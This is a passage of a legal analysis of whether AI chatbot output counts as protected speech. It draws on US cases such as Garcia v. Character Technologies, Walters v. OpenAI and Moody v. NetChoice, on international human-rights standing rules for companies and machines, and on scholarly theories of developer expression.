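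Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, which federal courts can grant on an important and debatable point of law. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the request. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early decisions about a new technology tend to shape later law and that delay would discourage speech. No appeals court had ruled on the question when the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. There was no trial, and Conway never decided the question she had left open.

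### The argument over the order

The sharpest criticism is that Conway relied on the wrong part of *Moody*. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by AEI, a conservative think tank, points out that Justice Barrett was discussing whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software removes other people's posts. Character Technologies was relying on its users' right to receive new text. If the listener's right is what matters, it is odd to make the answer depend on whether the company made an editorial decision. This objection is strong, but it does not supply a reason to call the text speech in the first place, which is what Conway found missing.

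AEI finds that reason in *Brown*, since chatbot characters communicate ideas through dialogue as video games do, and the Supreme Court did not think interactivity made any difference. Software has long controlled how game characters respond to players. Talking to a chatbot character is much like playing a game, so the comparison works well for the user's experience. It works less well for authorship, because people generally wrote the lines older games selected from, while nobody wrote the Daenerys character's replies.

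FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and argues that the First Amendment must protect AI output as it does expression made with any other tool. This argument is most persuasive when a user directs the output closely, as someone might when drafting a speech. Sewell used the app for company, so it is less natural to say he was expressing himself through the Daenerys character's replies.

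Other critics imagined what governments could do if chatbot output were not speech. In a post republished as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, law professor Jane Bambauer endorsed the example of a hypothetical Florida law banning ChatGPT from criticising Governor DeSantis. Becca Branum works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had joined another digital-rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a brief in the case. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), she called the ruling a "punt" and suggested that if output were not speech, a government could bar chatbots from recognising more than two genders. She stressed that such a rule would limit what users could learn.

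These examples show that output cannot fall entirely outside the First Amendment, but not that every output is speech for every purpose. The Supreme Court held in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) that government may not single out even unprotected speech because it dislikes the viewpoint, or ban conduct because of the ideas it expresses. A court could use that principle to strike down the DeSantis law and still let a jury consider whether a company was negligent in how it built a companion chatbot for children.

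Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers for the families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot works by "statistical correlation" and does not communicate any person's thoughts. He contrasted it with an algorithm that a programmer uses for a particular expressive purpose. According to TLPC's summary, a law clinic at the University of Colorado made a similar argument in a brief for Garcia's side and urged the court to wait for evidence. The families' claim that nobody intended what the characters said is in some tension with their accusation that the company deliberately designed the characters to seem human and foster dependence. Both can be true if the company intended a style of conversation but no message, though a judge would then have to decide whether choosing a style is enough to make the output speech.

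In the same Bloomberg Government article, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, took a different view, noting that output called speech is not necessarily protected, because it may still amount to incitement, threats or sexual exploitation. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution was more worried about juries. He observed that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and he did not want a jury deciding whether a work had portrayed suicide too favourably. Unlike a play, however, a chatbot can adapt its output to a lonely 14-year-old over ten months. That difference might matter to whether the law can restrict the output, even if it does not affect whether the output is speech.

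### Walters v. OpenAI and libel

Two days before Conway's order, a state judge in Georgia decided a libel case about ChatGPT. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, had asked the chatbot about a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

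Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. First, she found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given circumstances that included OpenAI's warnings about errors and Riehl's own doubts. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that it acted with "actual malice", which public figures must prove and which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Third, he had not shown any damages he could recover.

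Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected By The First Amendment?* (2025), an article by a New York law firm, contrasts this decision with *Garcia* and says it seems to suggest that the First Amendment protects outputs. That reading is generous. Cason applied the actual-malice rule, which comes from the First Amendment, and so assumed that constitutional limits on libel covered ChatGPT's words, but she did not have to decide whether those words were speech. Walters had no reason to deny that they were. The two cases do not really conflict, because a libel plaintiff needs the output to be a statement for which the company is responsible, while Garcia's lawyers were better off if it was not anyone's statement.

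A later libel suit may test the rule on fault further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false statements that he says its AI tools made about him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational", and its subtitle describes a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker". Whether or not a court accepts that theory, it could again decide the case under libel law without settling the status of outputs in general.

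### Later suits over injuries and state laws

Families had filed six suits against Character.AI and OpenAI by October 2025, and more suits have followed. In 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026) writes in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that the Florida suit gives other plaintiffs a model to follow whether or not it succeeds. No court is known to have ruled in that case on whether ChatGPT's outputs are speech.

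In another Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No decision had emerged by early December 2026. American judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so the court may never decide whether the First Amendment applies if it finds that OpenAI had no duty.

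In April 2026, California judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing in May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend alleged that he had used the chatbot to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. The order affected his freedom to receive any ChatGPT output, including output unrelated to her. But it was an emergency measure to protect her for a few weeks, and it set no precedent on whether the outputs were speech.

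Courts are more likely to decide the question in challenges to state laws, because the First Amendment is often the main issue in those cases. In October 2025, for example, California required chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit content for minors. Those duties depend on the subject of the output, so a court that regarded output as speech might apply strict scrutiny to at least some of them. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to make people appear naked. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemned such tools but thought the law far too broad to be constitutional. No ruling in that case is known. In the challenges to deepfake laws that courts have already decided, the challengers were mostly people or platforms sharing videos, which makes it easier to identify a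 human speaker.

Experts partly agree despite the lack of rulings. In *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, Navaroli (2026) found in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance, and doubted that the First Amendment should cover chatbots yet. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel that September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive, but a lot of it is not. Kate Ruane of CDT thought speech interests were clearly at stake and expected the main difficulty to be deciding what government may restrict and who is liable for harm.

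### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The most prominent First Amendment case involving an AI company in 2026 concerned government measures against Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, rather than chatbot output. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract. It later demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused, partly because it did not want the military to use them for mass surveillance of people in the United States. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures.

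Lawfare explained that Anthropic brought two cases because the department had invoked two legal powers. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for protected speech. FIRE, EFF and several other groups had supported Anthropic in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). EFF welcomed the result, but Guariglia (2026) noted in EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin had left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech.

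On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in the other case and upheld the blacklisting, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety and that exclusion from the supply chain was a serious penalty. But they found the advocacy had not caused the penalty. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the department kept trying to expand their relationship, and the department acted only after the company rejected the contract term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the law did not authorise the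 designation, so she did not decide the First Amendment question.

Katsas and Rao did not rule directly on whether usage limits are expression. But they accepted that Anthropic's refusal caused its exclusion, so they could not have rejected the claim for lack of a causal link if they had regarded the refusal itself as protected speech. They must therefore have treated declining a contract term as business conduct, separate from the company's public explanation of why it declined. A developer that wants to defend its usage limits as speech will have to overcome that distinction. It might more easily defend a model's refusal to write a poem, because the user receives that refusal as text the model generated, whereas a contract term only governs what a customer may do.

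## Who can hold the right: a machine, a company or only a human being?

Character Technologies and Anthropic both relied on free speech in their own names, as companies routinely do in American courts. Neither could take such a claim to the Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints only from individual people. The owner, editor or reader of a banned publication can sometimes complain to the Committee about how the ban affected them personally. The European Court of Human Rights lets companies complain for themselves, while the Inter-American Court generally does not. None of these bodies has recognised a machine as a rights holder.

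### Why an AI system cannot complain

Article 19 gives its rights to "everyone", and the rest of the treaty strongly suggests that this means only human beings. Under Article 2(1), each state promises to secure the treaty's rights, including freedom of expression, to "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The preamble derives those rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person". An advocate could argue that "everyone" has a wider meaning because the drafters wrote "every human being" in Article 6, on the right to life. But they also used "everyone" for the right to liberty and security of person, which they plainly wrote for people.

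The complaints procedure is narrower still. It comes from a separate treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), and applies only to states that have joined that treaty. The Committee may receive complaints from "individuals" who claim to be victims of a violation. They must give their names and must first have used domestic remedies, unless these take unreasonably long. A chatbot's complaint about its own suppression would not qualify, because there would be no individual whose rights the Committee could consider.

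A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as it already does with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but no such law followed. That status would not enable an AI system to bring a complaint to the Committee, which rejects complaints from companies even though they are legal persons. An AI system could not rely on Article 16, the right to recognition as a person before the law, either. That right also belongs to "everyone", so it would again be necessary to ask whether the word includes AI systems. The Covenant's text firmly supports the UN rapporteur and three counterparts, who affirmed in 2025 that AI cannot claim human rights.

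In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), the talking-cat case that both sides argued over in *Garcia*, an American appeals court also refused to hear a claim about the cat's own speech, partly because the cat, Blackie, was not a person. In a passage that Bomboy quotes, the judges added that "Blackie can clearly speak for himself", so his owners had no need to assert a right to free speech for him even if he had one.

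The judges did consider the owners' own rights. The couple lost because Augusta required the business licence to raise revenue, not to restrict speech or association. If the city had instead forbidden them to exhibit a cat that seemed to insult the mayor, the case would have been much harder, and Blackie's status would not have settled it. Likewise, a chatbot's status would not settle whether restricting its output violates its owner's rights.

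Copyright law is stricter, because it requires an author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a machine could not be listed as the author of a work. Bassini argues that copyright needs a human author, whereas protected speech can exist without a human speaker. Copyright rewards authors, while free expression also serves readers, so the contrast is sound only if a machine's text has some value to those readers.

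### Companies before the Human Rights Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee's rule on companies goes back to *A newspaper publishing company v. Trinidad and Tobago* (1989), a dispute about newsprint. The company published two newspapers that circulated throughout the Caribbean. It had to import its materials and needed the central bank's permission to buy the foreign currency to pay for them. In 1988 the bank allowed it far too little to keep printing, although other publishers reportedly received enough. The company believed this was because its papers had criticised the government. It asked the High Court for help, but the judges heard the case in scattered sessions over several months and then failed to deliver a judgment.

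The Committee never examined these serious allegations. It held that a company "as such" has no standing under the Optional Protocol, "regardless of whether its allegations appear to raise issues under the Covenant". The managing director had authority to complain on the company's behalf, but nobody had explained whether, or to what extent, the shortage had violated his own rights. Two firms with common owners failed for the same reason in a companion decision from the same day, the UN Human Rights Committee's *A publication and a printing company v. Trinidad and Tobago* (1989).

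Five years after the newspapers failed, a shopkeeper succeeded before the UN Human Rights Committee in *Singer v. Canada* (1994). He ran a stationery and printing business in Montreal, and most of his customers spoke English. From 1978 the Quebec authorities repeatedly summoned him for displaying English advertisements outside his shop. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the French-only rule in December 1988, but a week later Quebec passed a new law that still required French outdoors.

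Quebec cited the printing companies' case and objected that any rights at stake belonged to the company, Allan Singer Limited. Singer replied that the distinction was irrelevant. He had owned more than ninety per cent of the shares for many years, and two members of his family held the rest.

The UN Human Rights Committee allowed the complaint. It said that freedom of expression is by its nature "inalienably linked to the person", and held that Singer was free to impart information about his business in the language of his choice. The law had therefore affected him personally, "and not only his company". The Committee found a violation of Article 19(2).

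The UN Human Rights Committee generalised this approach in paragraph 9 of *General Comment No. 31* (2004), which begins, "The beneficiaries of the rights recognized by the Covenant are individuals". The Committee noted that people may enjoy many of these rights together with others, for example by worshipping or forming an association. It accepted that only individuals can submit complaints, but added that they may claim that a measure against a company or similar body violated "their own rights".

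The first sentence of that paragraph went further than the Trinidad decisions. In 1989 the Committee had dealt only with who may complain to it, so a lawyer could still argue that companies held Article 19 rights but had to enforce them elsewhere, perhaps in a national court. The Committee rejected most of that argument by naming individuals as the beneficiaries, though a national court that applies the treaty directly could still take a more generous view of companies. A developer's lawyer might point to the words "not only his company" in *Singer*, which suggest that the company had been affected too. But the Committee did not say the company had a right, and its later statement about beneficiaries is much clearer.

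*Singer* might be of limited help to the people behind a large AI developer. Singer ran the shop, owned nearly all of it, and wanted to put up signs about his own business. A typical shareholder in a developer has no part in what its model produces. A founder who controls the company resembles Singer as an owner, but she has never seen the satirical poem about the president and may not agree with how it portrays him. She would have to show that suppressing the poem restricted something she herself wanted to impart. An employee who wrote the model's rules of behaviour might have a better claim, if those rules express anything.

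### Companies before other courts

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also grants freedom of expression to "everyone", but the European Court of Human Rights reads the word differently. The applicant in *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990) was a company that sold satellite dishes for home use. In 1982 it wanted to demonstrate them at a Zürich exhibition by showing Soviet television, the only satellite television that a dish in Switzerland could then pick up. The Swiss authorities refused to allow this without Soviet consent, and the Soviet embassy did not reply to their request for it. Switzerland argued that Article 10 did not apply because the company had no interest in the Russian programmes and only wanted to sell dishes.

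The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that Article 10 applied to everyone, "whether natural or legal persons", regardless of the company's legal form or commercial purpose. The judges noted that the article itself mentions broadcasting "enterprises". They also held that it protects the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as the content, and that they did not need to ask why Autronic wanted to receive the programmes. They found that Switzerland had violated the company's freedom to receive information. Even the *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Bindschedler-Robert and Matscher* (1990), which argued that Article 10 did not apply to these facts, accepted that a commercial company can in principle rely on it.

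At the European Court of Human Rights, the owner may have more difficulty bringing a complaint than the company. Corporate Law and Governance (2008), a legal blog, discusses *Meltex Ltd v Armenia*, in which the Court held that Armenia had interfered with a company's freedom to impart information by refusing it broadcasting licences. The Court treated the company as legally separate from the people behind it, and held that a shareholder or director generally cannot complain about proceedings to which only the company was a party. A broadcaster's chairman should therefore complain to the Human Rights Committee in his own name and to the European Court in the company's name.

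The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from much of Latin America, takes a view closer to the Committee's. Panama asked it whether companies and other legal entities hold rights under the American Convention on Human Rights. In Advisory Opinion OC-22/16 of February 2016, the Court answered that they generally do not, because the Convention defines a "person" as "every human being". It recognised indigenous and tribal communities as holders of rights and allowed trade unions to claim certain rights under a separate protocol. A human being can still exercise a right through a company, but has to prove a close and direct connection to the company.

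In *Granier v. Venezuela* (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered Venezuela's refusal to renew the licence of RCTV, a television channel critical of President Chávez. The Court examined what the channel's shareholders, executives and journalists had each contributed to its communication with the public, and found that Venezuela had violated their freedom of expression. A test based on contribution would suit the staff of an AI developer better than one based on shareholding. An engineer who decides how a model handles political satire contributes more to its output than an investor does, but the engineer's contribution is much less direct than an on-air journalist's.

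American courts recognized corporate speech rights by first asking whether the speech itself was protected. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), banks and other businesses challenged a Massachusetts law that stopped them from spending money to influence a referendum on income tax. The Supreme Court asked whether the law restricted expression that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than starting with whether corporations have First Amendment rights. It reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on whether the speaker is a corporation or an individual. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), which began with a non-profit corporation's film criticizing Hillary Clinton, the Court relied heavily on *Bellotti* when it struck down limits on corporate spending in elections.

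Justice Scalia's remark about speech and "not speakers", which Character Technologies quoted in *Garcia*, comes from his separate opinion in *Citizens United*. In the same opinion, he wrote that the Bill of Rights protects individual men and women and not, for example, trees or polar bears. He thought corporations could speak because individuals have a right to speak in association with one another. On that reasoning, a developer can hold the right because there are people in it, but a model cannot, even though the remark, read literally, would cover a chatbot's output.

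The reasoning in *Bellotti* is more useful for defending outputs, since it rests on the value of speech to the public. But the banks in that case had people who decided what to say about the tax. The Court did not have to consider a message that nobody had decided on, so *Bellotti* gives clearer support to a developer's right to speak than to treating every output as the developer's speech.

### A banned chatbot

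Suppose a government orders internet providers to block a chatbot because it generates satirical poems about the president. The chatbot could not bring a claim anywhere. The table shows who else could, and for what, if each of the four laws applied. A "yes" means only that the claimant could ask for a ruling. The government might still persuade a court that the chatbot's output is not expression, or that the block is justified.

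| Law | The company | Its owners and staff | Users and readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | No | Yes, for loss of their own freedom to impart information | Yes, for information they can no longer seek or receive |
| European Convention | Yes, for its freedom to impart information | Rarely, if only the company went to court at home | Yes, if the ban affects them closely enough |
| American Convention | No | Yes, if they helped shape what the chatbot communicates | Possibly, for information they can no longer receive |
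| First Amendment | Yes, unless it is a foreign company operating abroad | Seldom, apart from the company's own claim | Yes, for speech they can no longer receive |

Under any of the four, users who publish what they make with the chatbot could also claim their own freedom to impart information.

The nearest ICCPR precedent is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication 1334/2004* (2009), about *Oina*, a newspaper in Uzbekistan with about 3,000 subscribers, published in Tajik, a local minority language. In 2001 officials cancelled its licence, forbade local printers to print it and then refused to register it again, accusing it of inciting ethnic hostility and insulting local officials. Its editor, Rakhim Mavlonov, and a regular reader, Shansiy Sa'di, complained together. The Committee found that Uzbekistan had violated Mavlonov's right to impart information and Sa'di's right to receive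 it.

Two members of the Committee, Nigel Rodley and Rafael Rivas Posada, objected to the finding on Sa'di's right to receive. They feared that every reader, viewer or listener of a suppressed medium would count as a victim, and thought Sa'di's claim came close to an *actio popularis*, a suit anyone may bring on the public's behalf. They would have relied instead on his rights as a member of the Tajik minority. Their objection matters for a chatbot with millions of users. But the majority did not share it, so a regular user of a banned chatbot has a reasonable precedent to cite.

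In that precedent, however, the UN Human Rights Committee called the public's right to receive information a "corollary" of the journalist's or editor's function of imparting it. The government could therefore argue that a chatbot has no editor, so its users have no corresponding right. The user's lawyer would reply that Article 19 lists seeking, receiving and imparting side by side and does not make the first two depend on the third. The treaty's wording favours the user, though the Committee has not had to choose between these readings in a case about a machine.

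The user would also need to live in a state that has joined the Optional Protocol. Turkey has joined, so a Grok user in Turkey could complain to the Committee after exhausting the Turkish courts. India and the United States have not joined, so their residents cannot use this procedure, even though Article 19 binds both states.

The Turkish reader could go to the European Court instead, but the Committee would not consider her complaint while the Court was examining the same matter. The Court is also more selective about which users can complain. Yaman Akdeniz, the law professor who commented on the Grok ban, complained after Turkey blocked the music sites Myspace and Last.fm. In 2014 the Court held that he was not a victim, because he had lost only one of many ways of listening to music. It did accept him as a victim in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), in which he and two other academics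 challenged a ban on YouTube. They used the site actively in their work, and the Court thought its information was not easy to find elsewhere. If a Grok user complained, the government would probably argue that other chatbots were still available.

Relying on *Autronic*, a publisher or law firm that used the chatbot in its work could also claim before the European Court that the ban interfered with its own freedom to receive information. The company would not need to show that it or the developer had created the outputs.

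In the Inter-American system, a company or campaign group can file a petition on behalf of others, but the Court will usually want to know which people the state has harmed. A developer could therefore start the case but would have to name its staff or users as the victims. The Court has long held that freedom of expression also belongs to the public that receives the expression, which helps users. *Granier* helps them less, because the victims in that case were people who had worked for the channel or owned shares in it.

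The closest American precedent concerns TikTok, which Congress voted in 2024 to ban unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok's American company and a group of people who posted videos on the app sued, and the Supreme Court heard their cases together. In January 2025 the Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened their free expression, and upheld the law because the government was concerned that China could obtain Americans' data. In 2020 the Court had held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. If the United States banned a chatbot that a Chinese developer ran entirely from China, the developer might be unable to bring a First Amendment claim, and the challenge would then have to come from the chatbot's American users.

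## Is an output the developer's expression?

A newspaper's owner can treat an article as the paper's speech without having written or read it. Some American scholars defend a similar claim for companies that train AI models. Salib (2024) credits Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo with the view that AI outputs are the programmers' protected speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) set out the case for creators' rights and openly discuss its weaknesses.

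### The argument from editorial choice

The argument runs as follows:

- Developers choose the data a model learns from, the goals they train it towards and the written rules it should follow.
- Those choices shape what the model produces.
- Shaping what a publication says is an editorial act, and free-expression law protects editorial acts.
- So the output is partly the developer's expression.

Nobody seriously disputes that developers make these choices or that the choices affect outputs, though they affect some much more than others. A rule that lets a model mock politicians helps explain why the user got her satirical poem about the president, but it does not explain the peacock.

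The claim that this influence is editorial is the hardest to defend. Volokh and his co-authors accept that an AI program has no self to express, but they compare a developer that tries to build a model with reliable answers to someone who founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. They argue that it should not matter that the developer uses algorithms and training data instead of hiring reporters and setting workplace procedures.

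They point out that this argument may protect too much. A corporation's hiring and budgeting also affect what it can say, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of that. The people who run a corporation usually write or approve its statements, whereas nobody at an AI company may have seen a given output. They cite Dan Burk, who compares AI-generated content to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where people find a meaning that nobody put there. They answer that developers design models to produce things people understand, and train them to favour some content and avoid other content. A small group that carefully tunes a model to reflect its own views may be using it to convey those views. But they concede that sorting outputs by the degree of human involvement would lead to "murky line-drawing", and that creators may have difficulty claiming outputs they could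 not predict. They think users' rights are a stronger basis for protection.

Another difficulty with the newspaper analogy is that no reporter writes a model's output. A publisher can claim an article it never read, but a reporter wrote that article and meant what it said. The analogy therefore supports a developer's claim to the policies it sets, as a publisher does, better than a claim to any particular sentence.

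### Search engines as editors, tools or advisers

The editorial argument was made about search engines before it was made about chatbots. When competitors accused Google of ranking its own services above theirs, Google commissioned a white paper that became Volokh and Falk (2012), *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*. They argued that ranking web pages is like deciding which news agency stories to put at the top of a front page. Software does the ranking, but engineers write it to carry out their own judgments. Google's engineers, for example, decided that the number of links from other sites was a good measure of a page's value. Two federal trial courts had already accepted the basic idea. One called Google's page rankings constitutionally protected opinions in *Search King v. Google* (2003), and the other refused to make Google and Microsoft list a man's website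 prominently in *Langdon v. Google* (2007).

In *Machine Speech* (2013), Tim Wu of Columbia Law School replied that courts should look at what a program is for. He observed that a car alarm uses an algorithm to decide when to send a message that everyone understands, but that it would be absurd to give it constitutional protection. Wu found that courts usually deny speech rights to businesses that merely carry or process information, and to tools that use information to perform a task. Ernest Hemingway may have written *The Sun Also Rises* on a Royal typewriter, but he decided how it ended, and Royal had no claim to the novel. A publisher is different because it selects the works it publishes. Wu therefore separated "speech products", such as newspapers and video games, from "communication tools".

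A chatbot has features of both a typewriter and a video game. Unlike Royal's typewriters, it can compose sentences and decline requests, so its developer has a better claim than Royal did that the output is its own expression. But Wu also thought that a designer who mainly wants to help users with a task has little room to communicate her own ideas, and most of what a general-purpose assistant does is help with tasks. If it drafts a letter to a landlord, the developer has contributed competence and perhaps a polite tone. An app built around fictional characters is more like a video game, at least where the company wrote the characters. Wu's distinction is therefore more useful for classifying a chatbot's individual functions than the whole chatbot.

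Grimmelmann (2014), in *Speech Engines*, preferred to see a search engine as an adviser, which learns what a user wants, researches it and recommends websites to her. Others had treated it as either a conduit, which owes websites neutral treatment, or an editor, which may rank them as it likes, and he thought both sides had neglected the user. In his view, the law should protect users' access to this advice and require loyalty from the company giving it. Suppose Google ranks tomato.com above tomato.org while knowing that most people who search for "tomato" would prefer the second site. This ranking is dishonest, even though no ranking is objectively correct, because Google has misled its users about its own assessment.

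The comparison to an adviser fits chatbots even better, since people ask them outright for advice. As an adviser, the developer still exercises some judgment, but on the user's behalf. If the developer were treated as an adviser rather than a newspaper editor, a government could more easily defend a law against secretly steering users towards the developer's commercial partners. It would still have trouble defending a law dictating which politicians the developer must recommend.

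### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The US Supreme Court addressed algorithms and editorial choice in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Texas barred large social media platforms from removing, demoting or labelling users' posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a law with similar aims. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but a majority explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

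Both companies have detailed standards on topics such as hate speech and false news, and write algorithms to apply them. The majority reasoned that when a platform decides which posts to show and in what order, the resulting compilation is its own expression, even though other people wrote the posts. Texas could not override those choices to produce a better balance of opinion.

Parts of this reasoning help AI developers. A compiler of others' speech does not need a clear message of its own, and it may accept nearly everything and still have a right to exclude the few things it dislikes. A developer whose model answers almost every request could therefore say that its few prohibitions are editorial choices. The majority also did not require that readers attribute the content to the platform, which helps a company whose users know that none of its staff wrote the answer.

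But users chose to publish every post in a Facebook feed, and the platform's expression lies in selecting among those posts. A chatbot's answer is new text, so there is no existing speech to select from, unless one counts the millions of works in the training data. The majority also set aside feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without independent content standards. A developer's written rules take its model out of that category, but much of a typical answer still responds to what the user asked for. The majority limited its conclusions to "the current record" and needed Justice Amy Coney Barrett's vote for those about the feeds. Justice Clarence Thomas considered this discussion unnecessary to the decision, so lower courts may treat it as weighty guidance rather than a binding rule.

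Barrett, writing separately, thought the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts supporting a candidate, even when they write an algorithm to find the posts and software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. She left open, for a case with more evidence, whether owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" are still making an expressive choice, the question that influenced Judge Conway in *Garcia*.

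Her approach nonetheless suggests that a chatbot's developer would need to prove there was a human decision behind the output. A company could show this with a specific written policy on political satire and evidence that its model follows it. A company that had only trained its model to be helpful would have much less evidence of such a decision.

### Speech certainty

Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose a rule that would defeat the developer's claim almost entirely. They argue that words are a person's speech only if she knows for certain what she is saying when she says it. She may choose her words badly, and her audience may misunderstand them, but she knows what they are. Austin and Levy think the First Amendment has always assumed this, and that nobody had to say so until machine learning made a different kind of "speech" possible.

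Austin and Levy illustrate the rule with three imaginary social networks. On MeatUp, a programmer who hates vegetables writes code that blocks any post containing the word "eggplant". The feed is her speech because the code does exactly what she told it to do. On PlumsUp, the programmer wants only pictures of plums. She calculates that an image is 78 per cent likely to show a plum if at least 70 per cent of it is purple, and writes code to admit such images. Some eggplants and lilacs get through, but the feed is still her speech because it follows her rule. On PlumGPT, the programmer trains a model to recognise plums. It is right 88 per cent of the time, but she did not write the rules it uses and cannot fully explain them. Austin and Levy conclude that she cannot know what her network will publish, so the feed is not her speech, even though her model identifies plums more accurately than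 the PlumsUp code does.

Their article focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and on platforms that rank, recommend and remove posts. It also mentions AI companies, and its reasoning extends naturally to chatbots, because developers cannot fully explain them and their software usually picks each word partly at random. How much this reasoning excludes depends on the kind of output.

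Suppose an employee writes the refusal message "This service does not discuss heads of state", and the software displays it whenever a request contains the president's name. The developer knows both the words and the rule that triggers them, so the message is as much the developer's speech as the ban on eggplants is MeatUp's. If a trained model decides which requests trigger the message, the developer still knows the words but not when they will appear. On Austin and Levy's reasoning, the message would be the developer's speech, but the decision to show it to a particular user would not. Many chatbots generate a new refusal each time, so their developers don't know the words either.

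Suppose a developer's employee writes two pages describing a pirate who despises kings, and the model plays the part. The two pages are plainly human expression, but under speech certainty the pirate's replies are not, because the employee cannot know them in advance. That seems too strict, since a reader would recognise the employee's invention in every reply, much as an audience can recognise a writer's scenario in an improvised play. However, improvising actors choose and mean their own lines, so the comparison supports a claim to the character more than to everything the character says.

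Suppose a user asks how to adapt her grandmother's dumplings for a kitchen high in the Andes, and the model answers freely. Nobody at the company anticipated the question, and the answer lacks speech certainty. Even without the speech certainty requirement, the developer's claim is weak, because it contributed only a general aim of being accurate and useful. If the developer deliberately allowed political satire, its claim to the satirical poem falls between its claims to the dumpling answer and the pirate example.

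The best reply to Austin and Levy starts from their own concession that an unexpected bug does not deprive a programmer of speech certainty, because the machine is still executing the code she wrote. But a programmer surprised by a bug does not know what she is saying. In their examples, who wrote the rules seems to matter much more than whether she knows the result. They would then need to explain why writing a rule in code counts as expression while training a model on chosen examples and written guidelines does not, especially when training may carry out the programmer's wishes more accurately. They answer that traditional code contains the programmer's judgment directly, while a mathematical procedure sets the rules of a trained model. This is a real difference in control, but it is a difference of degree, and they use it to draw an all-or-nothing line.

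*Moody* is also awkward for Austin and Levy. They stress that Facebook and YouTube already used machine learning to apply their standards, yet five justices thought the feeds were expressive. They reply that the Court had an undeveloped record and might change its mind once it understood the technology. That is possible, but Barrett's opinion gives judges a less drastic option, which is to ask in each case how closely the output follows a human choice.

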